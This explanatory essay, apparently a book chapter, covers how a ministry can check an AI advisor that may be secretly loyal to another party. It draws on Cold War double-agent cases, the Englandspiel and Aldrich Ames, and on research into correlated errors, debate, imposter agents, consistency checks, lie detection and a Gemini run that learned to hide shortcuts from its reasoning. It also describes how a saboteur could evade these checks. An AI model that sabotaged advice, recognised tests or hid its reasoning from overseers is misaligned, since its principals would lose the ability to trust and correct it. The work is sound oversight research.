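When the ministry has a new question that a known-answer test can't cover, such as whether the gas supplier would accept a lower price in spring, it can compare answers from several sources. Their agreement is evidence only if each source could have been wrong while the others were right.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the ministry has three sources, and each has a 20% chance of being false, meaning that it secretly serves another party. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three are false is:

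0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If one party controls all three sources, they are either all loyal or all false, so the chance that all three are false is 20%, the same as for a single source.

Now suppose that loyal sources give the right answer and false ones all tell the same lie. Three independent sources agree when all are loyal (51.2% of the time) or all are false (0.8%), so an agreed answer is a lie only about 1.5% of the time. Sources under common control always agree, so their agreement leaves the risk of a lie at 20%.

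The ministry rarely knows which situation it is in. If it sees a 10% chance of common control, the risk that all three sources are false is:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%

A small chance of common control more than triples the risk. Adding sources barely helps, because with ten of them the second term falls almost to zero but the first stays at 2%. The ministry would gain more by investigating whether its sources are under common control than by finding an eleventh source.

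### Cuba's double agents

The Germans' agents in Britain confirmed one another's reports because MI5 controlled them all, and the CIA later had the same problem in Cuba. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer based in Czechoslovakia, defected in Vienna on 6 June 1987. Anderson and Van Atta report in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was a double agent. Their false reports had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan. *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, puts the number of double agents at more than four dozen.

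The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference in Havana that July at which ten of the CIA's sources said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they ever met the CIA. On paper they had looked independent of one another. They included a tuna boat captain, a doctor, an airline cabin inspector and officials of the Sugar Ministry and the Bank of Cuba. Some said they had met their CIA contacts in Spain or Panama, others in India or Japan. One said the CIA had awarded him a medal.

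Cuba turned some of the CIA's real agents and also offered the CIA recruits of its own. Begoum described a subtle way of offering recruits long before Aspillaga defected. A service works out which people its opponent would most like to recruit, recruits them first and waits for the opponent to approach them. A Cuban defector told Latell that Cuban intelligence did this whenever it learned that a CIA officer was interested in someone. Choosing sources from many walks of life therefore gives little protection if the opponent can predict who will be chosen.

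Aspillaga was himself a single source. A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga might be misleading the United States, and such a lie could have made the CIA discard loyal agents. Cuba seemed to confirm his story when its state television showed CIA officers and their agents at secret drop sites. But if Cuba had sent Aspillaga, it would have controlled both him and the broadcasts. The names and dates he supplied were better evidence, and they convinced CIA officials who spoke to Anderson and Van Atta.

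East Germany did much the same. Its former spymaster, Markus Wolf, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent who had worked there had either been a double agent from the start or become one. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, which summarises an article by the CIA's former chief historian Benjamin Fischer, reports that Wolf did this partly by identifying a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sending him double agents. Wolf had a motive to boast, but Robert Gates, a former CIA director, did not, and he also said that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency. Their agreement is convincing because their interests were opposed.

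What the CIA learned is less clear. *The 10 Commandments of Counterintelligence* (Olson, 2001) lists the Cuban "debacle" among the cases every counterintelligence officer should study. Olson, who had headed the CIA's counterintelligence center, wrote that case officers want their agents to be genuine and that senior managers resist outside scrutiny. Fischer, who had once sued the agency, complained that no serious inquiry followed and that the CIA defended the double agents because they had supplied some good intelligence. Univision's *Fidel Castro* reports that the CIA stepped up its counterintelligence against Cuba, but Cuba continued to have successes, including its spy Ana Montes.

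### How often AI models make the same mistake

Ten copies of one model count as one source, and asking a single model twice tests only its consistency. Models from different developers may not be independent sources either, because they may have learned from the same books and websites, or one developer may have trained its model on another's output.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong. The first set had 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, so two models picking wrong options at random would have matched a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models matched about 60% of the time. On a second set, with up to ten options per question, pairs drawn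 from 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. A ministry that compared two models' answers to the first set would therefore have had no warning on about 60% of the questions both got wrong.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A principal who buys the two best advisors available may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so different brand names are weak evidence of separate origins.

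Results were worse on a specialist subject in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably identify the right answer.

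Some of this overlap may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed.

These studies measured honest mistakes, not sabotage, but the overlap in mistakes still makes a second opinion less reliable. If sabotaged advice resembles a mistake the second model would make anyway, that model will endorse it. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues used models as graders, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as correct.

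The independence of two models also depends on how the disloyalty arose. A loyalty that an employee plants in one company's model does not affect a competitor's model, but text planted on public websites could affect both.

### Setting advisors against each other

A second advisor can also argue against the first one's advice. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and other researchers proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker human or AI judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer, much as the ministry's advisor does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with the consultant than with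 a debate, and many human judges made mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not much above the 50% expected from guessing, while a lone consultant left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among the quarter or so of participants who were most confident after a debate, 75% were right.

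AI judges gained less from debate. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, neither was true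 and debate made no difference.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, found that extra turns helped a weak judge, but also that the debaters easily swayed the judge.

It is unclear whether truth has a natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for what they believed. But when Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up more often (25.8% of the time) than a copy that was alone in holding the wrong one (17.7%).

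Carro and colleagues always had one debater defend the right answer, but a ministry cannot be sure that either of its advisors will. If one party controls both advisors, they can argue vigorously about the gas price while neither mentions the two-year contract. Elasky and colleagues also chose problems with checkable answers, and they leave open whether their results extend to subjects where answers cannot be checked.

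### Lessons from chess

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed giving a chess player advice from both friendly and hostile advisors without telling the player which was which. According to the paper, the best moves can look strange to a person, so a friendly advisor must also find moves that look good.

Members of the web forum LessWrong tried a version with people. *Deception Chess* reports the first game, in which a weak player named Alex faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players. One was honest and two were trying to make him lose. Alex won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest advisor. That liar had planned to give good advice first and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal.

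The honest advisor once recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake. The same liar objected that the queen might get trapped. He thought he had made this danger up, but an engine later showed that it was real. Near the end, the honest advisor proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple win, and the others were too suspicious to accept. Alex did well partly because he judged the moves instead of trying to work out who was lying.

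A newcomer to chess lost the second game. His advisors were much stronger than Alex's, and again two of the three were lying. Short of time, he captured a rook on the advice of someone he had correctly identified as a liar, while the honest advisor insisted it was a horrible blunder. The organiser never arranged a third game, so the two results are little more than anecdotes, but in both games the player's guess about who was honest had little to do with the outcome.

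Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, ran a larger test with AI models. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move and voted, and in some games one copy was an imposter who argued for weak moves. The table shows the median position at the end of 20 games, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A positive number means the team was ahead.

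| Team | Final position |
|---|---|
| Four loyal members | +198 |
| Four loyal members, warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest member | +91 |
| One imposter, no warning | −284.5 |
| One imposter, members warned | +145 |
| One imposter, outside detector removes suspects | +262 |

A warning helped teams with an imposter but hurt teams without one, because their loyal members began to accuse one another and even themselves. If we treat these medians as averages, the warning worsened a loyal team's result by about 150 centipawns and improved an infiltrated team's by about 430. The warning would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an imposter were above about 26%.

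A judge built from the same model as the team missed 61% of the imposters. The outside detector, a separate small model that read the discussion without joining it, did much better. But Le Mercier and colleagues had trained it on many labelled examples of earlier imposters, and no ministry has a collection of memos it knows to be sabotaged.

### Sources that can fail separately

A ministry can look for a second advisor with a different developer, different training data and, if possible, opposed interests. Finke and Casper found that some models play down their own maker's controversies, so a competitor's model would be a useful check on advice about that maker. The ministry should choose the second advisor itself and vary its choice. It should also give each advisor its own access to the files, because two honest models that read the same slanted summary will probably reach the same wrong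 conclusion.

Human experts should write down their view before they see the advice, as in a known-answer test. Otherwise, their agreement may only show that the memo was persuasive. Carro and colleagues provide indirect support for keeping judgments separate. When they combined people's individual votes after a debate, giving confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the people who also discussed the debate in groups, individual accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. The votes were not fully independent, though, because everyone in a group had read arguments by the same model. Experts may also have learned about the supplier from trade press that was in the advisor's training data.

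The ministry also needs evidence chosen by someone other than the advisor. Suppose the advisor left 2,000 documents out of its memo, and 20 of them point to the supplier's shortage of cash. If staff read 150 of the omitted documents at random, they have about a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 20, though they still have to recognise what it means. Checking the memo's figures against totals the ministry already knows is less useful, because a careful saboteur can make false figures match those totals.

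### When the advisor is much abler than its checkers

All these checks become less useful as the advisor becomes more capable than the sources it is checked against. Suppose a decision has two options. A loyal advisor picks the right one 90% of the time, a saboteur always recommends the wrong one, and the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that its advisor is a saboteur. An independent checker also chooses between the options. The table shows how likely sabotage is after the checker and the advisor agree or disagree, and how often the checker would contradict a loyal advisor.

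| Checker is right | Chance of sabotage if they agree | Chance of sabotage if they disagree | Contradicts a loyal advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 56% | 18% |
| 70% | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| 55% | 17% | 23% | 46% |

One comparison is very informative if the checker is as able as the advisor, but it hardly changes the original 20% if the checker is right only 55% of the time. When that weaker checker disagrees with a loyal advisor, the advisor is right 88% of the time. A ministry that rejected every disputed recommendation would therefore lose a lot of good advice, including ideas its own experts could not have had. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier experiments with four kinds of oversight game, in which debate did best but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

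The ministry can narrow the gap between its checkers and the advisor by giving the checkers smaller questions. An accountant who could not plan a gas strategy can still find out whether the supplier has a loan due in March. But someone has to know that the loan is worth asking about, and if the advisor understands the market far better than anyone else, it may be the only one that does.

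## Controlling what the advisor is told

A ministry that knows less about gas markets than its advisor can still decide what the advisor reads. Staff can change one detail in that material and ask the same question again. They have to predict how a loyal advisor's response to the change would differ from a disloyal one's, but they don't need to know the right answer.

### Canary traps

The best-known use of such a channel is the *canary trap*. Someone who suspects a leak gives each suspect a slightly different version of a document and waits to see which version gets out. Tom Clancy coined the name in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, but intelligence services already used the method. Five phrases with two possible wordings each yield 2⁵ = 32 versions, enough to identify the leaker among 32 suspects if the leaker repeats all five phrases.

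The energy ministry could set a canary trap by giving each of three AI advisors a different figure for the highest price it will accept: €41, €42 and €43. If the supplier then asks for exactly €42, the ministry would have reason to suspect the advisor that received that figure and everyone who handled its files. The trap can detect leaks but not bad advice. An advisor that hides the supplier's shortage of cash in an annex doesn't have to send anything to anyone, so the trap would not catch it.

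### The Englandspiel

In the Second World War, British officers built a test into their agents' radio messages and then disregarded the results for more than a year. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), set up in 1940 to support resistance in occupied Europe, gave each radio operator a *security check*, a deliberate mistake to make at an agreed place in every message. A captured operator could surrender his code and send whatever the Germans wanted, but leave out the mistake so that SOE would know he had been captured.

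Huub Lauwers parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, he sent 17 messages before his arrest and included his security check, a wrong letter at the sixteenth place or a multiple of it, in every one. The Germans arrested him on 6 March 1942, and Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr asked him to keep transmitting. Lauwers agreed, as his British instructions allowed. He first sent three messages he had encoded before his arrest, with the check in place. On 19 March he sent the first message Giskes had written and left the check out. The Germans knew such checks existed, so he told them his was to misspell the word "stop".

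MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received SOE's radio traffic at the time. It noticed the missing check and told SOE. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed the next agent's arrival only briefly. On the night of 27 March, Nol Baatsen parachuted in and the Germans seized him. Lauwers continued partly because he assumed that London had understood his warning and was deceiving the Germans in return.

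SOE also helped the Germans repair their mistake when another captured operator, Han Jordaan, left out his check. London reminded him to use it, and he then had little choice but to reveal it to Giskes. The same thing happened in France, as Bross (1967) recounts in *SOE in France*. MI6, by contrast, broke off contact when a message from one of its captured operators lacked the check, and the Germans never managed to deceive it through those radios.

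The deception, which the Germans called the *Englandspiel* or "England game", grew quickly. SOE announced new arrivals over radios that the Germans controlled, and Dutch policemen working for the Germans met the agents where they landed. Lashmar and Staerck (1998) used newly released SOE files to report, in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, that the Germans were running 18 radio channels by April 1943. A month later, an SOE memo described a complete sabotage organisation of 62 cells and about 420 men, but it existed only in the messages the Germans sent.

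Giskes arranged successes that London could confirm from other sources. In August 1942 the Germans used blank ammunition to stage an attack on a radio station. Dutch newspapers reported it, and SOE decorated Taconis, who was in a German prison. A year later the Germans blew up an old barge full of scrap in Rotterdam. Time's *Operation North Pole* adds that German agents secretly escorted some shot-down British airmen to Spain.

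But Giskes could not send the network's leaders to London. Whenever SOE asked one of them to come and report, the Germans made excuses and sometimes announced that he had died. By the end of May 1943 none of the agents had come back, and the Dutch colonel Mattheus de Bruijne refused to supply any more.

Two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943 and reported from Switzerland that November that the Germans controlled the whole organisation. Giskes had already told London that the pair had changed sides. He ended the deception on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, uncoded message to SOE. The British nevertheless detained the two men for more than three weeks around the Normandy landings without charging them, according to Hansard (1953), the record of parliamentary debates.

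Accounts of the losses differ. Lashmar and Staerck report that SOE sent 56 agents up to October 1943, that the Germans met 43 of them on arrival and that eight survived. In Hansard's *British Secret Service Mr H M G Lauwers* (1953), the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, accepted as "substantially correct" a figure of 54 captured agents, 47 of whom the Germans executed. TracesOfWar counts 95 drops, which gave the Germans about 15 tonnes of explosives, 2,300 pistols and 75 radio transmitters. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men.

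### How London explained the warnings away

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed another warning sign. Early in 1943, about 20% of messages from other countries arrived too garbled to decode, because frightened operators made mistakes. *The lighter side of sabotage* (Rouse, 1998), a review of Marks's memoir, reports that the Dutch messages were perfect. If free Dutch operators had made errors at the same rate, the chance of even 20 perfect messages in a row would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. But Englandspiel.eu's *Secret services* mentions one Dutch operator whose messages were sometimes indecipherable, and the Germans had also captured him.

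Marks then ran a test over the channel by sending a message so garbled that only a trained codebreaker could read it. A genuine operator would have asked London to repeat it, but a German expert might decode it. No request came, and Marks thought there was "no other conceivable explanation" than capture, as Malcher quotes him in *Leo Marks head of SOE Codes and Cyphers*. In July 1943 a British operator ended a message with HH, the German sign-off for "Heil Hitler", and the receiving operator immediately replied with the same letters. Marks's superiors were still not persuaded. These stories depend largely on Marks's account, and his first report is missing from the archives. The missing checks are better documented, because a later head of the Dutch section confirmed them in 1945.

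London had some reason to excuse the missing checks, because weak transmitters garbled many messages and a check could be a single letter. But SOE investigated each missing check separately and never looked at the whole series. Suppose a free operator's check went missing 10% of the time, a high rate for a man who had included it 17 times out of 17, and a captured operator always left it out. Each missing check would then multiply the odds of capture by 10. If London had begun with a 10% chance that the Germans held Lauwers, one missing check would have raised it to 53% and three to over 99%. A faulty transmitter could have spoiled several checks in a row, so three might be weaker evidence than this, but they would still have justified pausing the drops.

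SOE's own review found that serious doubts had arisen as early as July 1942, and criticised a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions". Rouse suggests that SOE was afraid to admit the truth because MI6 might have taken it over. A ministry can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how many bad results will make it stop relying on the advisor, and by giving that decision to someone who did not choose the advisor. It should also keep the results from the advisor, or it may repeat SOE's mistake with Jordaan.

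### Changing only the beneficiary

Marks's garbled message worked as a test because a free operator and a German codebreaker would respond to it differently. For an AI advisor, the most useful thing to change is who benefits from bad advice. Suppose the ministry suspects that its advisor favours a supplier called Norgas. Staff write a case about a contract with Norgas, then make a second version that changes only the company's name. They give each version to a separate fresh instance of the advisor, so that neither instance sees both. Graders then read the two resulting memos with the company names removed and decide which serves the ministry better, or whether they are equally good. Staff can also compare the Norgas version with one that names no company.

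Honest errors should be about equally common in both versions, but a secret loyalty to Norgas should make only one version worse. Lynch and colleagues used much the same logic when they varied what the developer would supposedly do with a model's labels.

Suppose the ministry runs 200 pairs. The advice is worse for the ministry in the Norgas version in 30 pairs, better in 12 and equally good in 158. A suitable statistical test is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It sets the ties aside and asks whether the other 42 pairs could plausibly have split this unevenly by chance:

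z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 18 / 6.48 ≈ 2.8

If the name made no difference, each of the 42 pairs would be like a fair coin toss, and 42 tosses give 30 or more heads only about 0.4% of the time. The ministry therefore has good evidence that the name affects the advice, though it cannot tell which of the 30 memos the advisor slanted. It should also count how many companies it tests, because a loyal advisor tested on 20 companies would have about an 8% chance of producing at least one result this strong.

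Pairing needs far fewer cases than counting outcomes, which took about 600 decisions to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 55%. Suppose that fall happens because the advisor spoils one memo in ten, cutting its chance of success from 60% to 10%. Luck makes this hard to detect from outcomes alone, but graders can compare the spoiled memo with a good one on the same problem. If random variation makes the Norgas memo worse in 5% of pairs and better in another 5%, and sabotage makes it worse in a further 10%, about 120 pairs are enough for the same error rates. The ministry can also run these comparisons without waiting for real decisions.

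This saving depends on graders who can recognise the better memo and on an advisor whose answers are fairly consistent. If random variation accounts for 20% of pairs in each direction, the test needs about 310 pairs. The ministry can measure this variation by submitting the same case twice. The pairs must also come from different cases, because 200 rewordings of one gas contract might all repeat the same chance result.

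A difference between the two versions can have an innocent cause. If Norgas has a record of honouring its contracts and the other company does not, a loyal advisor should treat them differently. Staff should therefore choose companies with similar records and put the relevant history in the files. Even then, a significant result may come from a bias the advisor learned from its training data rather than from a loyalty that someone planted. The ministry would still have reason not to use that advisor on contracts with Norgas.

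### What the advisor can infer

The test fails if the advisor recognises Norgas under another name. A pipeline route, a currency or a habit of style may reveal the supplier's identity. The advisor would then sabotage both memos, and the graders would rate them equal. In the example with 120 pairs, if the advisor recognised Norgas in 80% of the disguised versions, sabotage would make the Norgas memo worse in only 2% of pairs instead of 10%. The ministry would then need about 1,850 pairs to detect it.

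The advisor may also infer who is asking. If it is disloyal only to this ministry, changing the supplier's name will reveal nothing. Staff would have to vary the client as well, for example by presenting the same contract as a private company's problem. The ministry's templates and official phrases could still identify it. An advisor that recognises the comparison as a test could also give good advice in both versions. A clear difference in the advice is therefore much stronger evidence of sabotage than the lack of a difference is of honesty.

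The ministry can also withhold information about its own procedures, such as whether it will consult a second AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that wants to steer a decision and can predict what the second AI will recommend. Suppose the advisor wants the ministry to pay €100, the other AI will recommend €80, and the ministry gives the two figures equal weight. If the advisor knows that the ministry will consult the other AI, it recommends €120 and the ministry pays €100. If the chance of consultation is one half, the advisor's best choice is to recommend €104. The ministry then pays €104 without the second opinion and €92 with it. The same uncertainty makes an honest advisor's recommendation less accurate. The model also assumes that the ministry averages the figures without suspecting manipulation.

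### A false report that matches every total

All these tests compare answers over many cases. A simpler safeguard is to check the advisor's claims against figures the principal already has, but *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that this can fail badly. In its example, doctors know that a risky treatment will help 40 of every 100 patients, but not which ones. They give an AI one more fact about each patient, which divides the 100 into groups of 40 and 60, and ask how many patients in each group the treatment will help. They treat everyone in a group if the treatment will help at least half of its members.

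| Patients who need treatment | Group of 40 | Group of 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| False report | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An honest report leads the doctors to treat only the right 40 people. The false report leads them to treat the other 60, because 40 out of 60 is two thirds. They make the wrong choice for all 100 patients, yet the report matches the only total they know. If each correct treatment scores +1 and each wrong one −1, the honest report scores +40 and the false one −60. Without a report, the doctors would treat nobody and score 0.

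Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI can distinguish. Suppose the doctors instead reveal a fact that separates only 19 patients from the other 81. Even if all 40 people who need treatment were among the 81, they would make up less than half of that group, so no report that matched the known total could persuade the doctors to treat the larger group. The AI could get at most 19 patients treated, which limits both the wrong treatments a disloyal AI could cause and the right ones a loyal AI could secure.

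| Patients the fact separates | Best score with a loyal AI | Worst score with a disloyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | +19 | −19 |
| 40 | +40 | −60 |

The best choice depends on how likely the AI is to be disloyal. If the chance is 20%, revealing the fact that separates 40 patients has an expected score of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20, compared with 11.4 for the fact that separates 19. The more limited fact is better if the chance is above about one third, and above one half the doctors should reveal nothing. These figures assume that the revealed fact could be as useful to a loyal AI, and as harmful if given to a disloyal one, as the totals allow.

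The doctors can do better if they also know something about how much a fact could reveal. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients need treatment, and the AI is as likely to be disloyal as loyal. Fudenberg and Liang's formula then favours a fact that could prove that someone needs treatment but could never lower anyone's chance of needing it below about 16%. A loyal AI would correctly pick out about 16 patients, for a score of +16. A disloyal one could also get 16 people treated, but a few of them would need treatment anyway, so the loss would be only about 11. But the doctors would have to know this limit without knowing how the fact relates to the need for treatment.

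The model covers a single round of decisions and an AI that is either wholly loyal or wholly hostile. It fits a ministry that handles a hundred similar small contracts and knows from experience that about 40 will be good value. The ministry could let the advisor pick out a few of them and decide the rest by a fixed rule. A ministry considering one ten-year gas contract has no such estimate, and withholding files makes the advice worse. If staff removed the supplier's accounts, even a loyal advisor could not discover that the supplier was short of cash.

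With many small contracts, the ministry can also test some of the advice before following the rest. In the medical example, the doctors could first treat five of the 60 patients. If the report were true, the chance that none of the five needed treatment would be only about (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, so five failures would expose the lie before the doctors treated the other 55.

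## Questioning the advisor and reading its internal state

The tests so far judge an advisor by its advice. A principal can also question the advisor about that advice and, with access to the model, examine what happens inside it as it answers. Intelligence services hoped the polygraph would give them similar access to people's minds.

### What the polygraph measures

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. If the person reacts more strongly to a question such as "Have you given secrets to a foreign service?" than to other questions, the examiner treats this as a sign of deception. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying. An honest person who fears a false accusation may also react strongly, and a liar who stays calm may not react at all.

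American services used the polygraph widely anyway. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that the CIA tested recruits, retested staff about every five years and tested foreigners who wanted to marry its officers. Investigators suspected Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, of letting the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, into the US embassy in Moscow, and polygraph tests supported his denial.

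In polygraph tests, the questioning sometimes mattered more than the charts. In 1983 Edward Lee Howard, a CIA trainee bound for Moscow, made damaging admissions during a test, and the agency dismissed him. He later betrayed several of its operations to the KGB. The polygraph has a poor record as a way of clearing people. Some of Cuba's double agents passed it, and the US National Research Council later judged it too inaccurate for screening staff.

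### How Aldrich Ames passed

Aldrich Ames headed the CIA branch that looked for signs of trouble in the agency's Soviet operations. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten CIA and FBI sources.

Ames took a routine polygraph test on 2 May 1986, his first in ten years. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his job involved recruiting Soviets, that a recent defector might have told Moscow about him, and that he worried about being approached in Rome, his next post. The examiner repeated the questions, decided he was truthful and described him as "bright [and] direct".

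In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. An investigator found that he had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage, and Treasury records showed three large cash transactions. The CIA wanted to polygraph him again but waited for his next routine test to avoid alerting him.

In that test, on 12 April 1991, Ames did not react when the examiner asked whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. The examiner also asked whether he was hiding financial difficulties, although the suspicion was that he had too much money. Ames did react to a question about concealed contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped and recorded the test as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner saw no reaction and passed him. The first examiner noted that he did not think Ames was a spy, though he was "not 100% convinced because of the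 money situation".

The CIA finished a background check on Ames on the day of the first session. Several colleagues had commented on his spending, but nobody gave the results to the examiners. Ames later said the KGB never trained him to beat the test and only told him to relax.

Several current and former examiners told the CIA's inspector general that Ames's polygraph charts were invalid because the examiners who tested him had been too friendly to make him fear detection. The same defence could be made for almost any missed spy. The FBI reread the charts in June 1993 and thought the examiner had never resolved the 1986 reaction. It also saw signs of deception on questions about disclosing secrets. But the FBI was already investigating Ames by then, so its readers may have seen what they expected to see.

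Passing the test made investigators less suspicious of Ames, and after a reassuring report about his wife's family they put the inquiry on hold in autumn 1991. Meanwhile, the CIA had spent a year investigating another employee, who often had trouble with polygraph tests and spent more than his or her salary. The extra money came from a spouse's inheritance. The investigation proved unrelated to the lost sources, but the CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations.

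A joint CIA and FBI team put Ames on a list of 29 priority suspects in 1991, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1994) the team did not ask for financial records for ten months. Bank records then led investigators back to Ames by showing that many of his deposits coincided with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. In 1993 the FBI tapped his telephone and searched his rubbish and his house, where it found computer files about his dealings with the KGB. Agents arrested him on 21 February 1994.

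### Cross-examining a model

An interrogator can also look for contradictions between answers, as the British officer did when he rehearsed Eddie Chapman's story about the explosions. With a model, the principal can put each question to a fresh instance that has no access to the other instances' answers.

The energy ministry could ask four instances for the chance that the gas supplier is in financial trouble, the chance of a price cut if it is, the chance of a price cut if it isn't, and the overall chance of a price cut. The first three answers determine the fourth:

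P(cut) = P(trouble) × P(cut | trouble) + P(no trouble) × P(cut | no trouble)

| Advisor | Trouble | Cut if in trouble | Cut if not | Stated chance of a cut | Implied chance of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Careless saboteur | 50% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Careful saboteur | 17% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The careless saboteur lies only about the price cut, so its four answers cannot all be true. The careful one also understates the chance of financial trouble, so its answers agree and it passes the consistency check. But it then has to defend a claim about the supplier's accounts, which an accountant can check more easily than a forecast. Cross-examination is therefore useful even against a consistent saboteur if it forces the saboteur to lie about something the ministry can verify.

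Honest models also contradict themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for contradictions in tasks where people cannot easily judge the answers. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible because a record stands until somebody beats it.

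A follow-up by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how much money a trader could make from a model's contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a bet against either one costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if that candidate loses. The two bets cost 80 cents together, and at least one candidate must lose, so the trader makes at least 20 cents. The paper also found that more consistent models tended to make more accurate forecasts.

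Consistency therefore partly measures skill, and a capable saboteur may contradict itself less than a weak but loyal advisor. As with forecast errors, the ministry would learn more from the direction of the contradictions than from their number. For example, it could check whether an advisor's direct answers regularly favour signing more than its other answers imply.

Another method is to follow a suspected lie with unrelated questions. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and trained a simple classifier on the answers. The classifier was trained on one model's lies but also worked on other models, including some that researchers had trained to lie. Those models are now old, and because the method detects lies, it may miss a sabotaged memo that contains only true statements.

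### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an advisor wrote in its reasoning that it should hide the supplier's debts to protect the supplier, the ministry would have strong evidence of sabotage. Reasoning with no sign of sabotage is much weaker evidence that the advice is honest, because training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does.

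Google found an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

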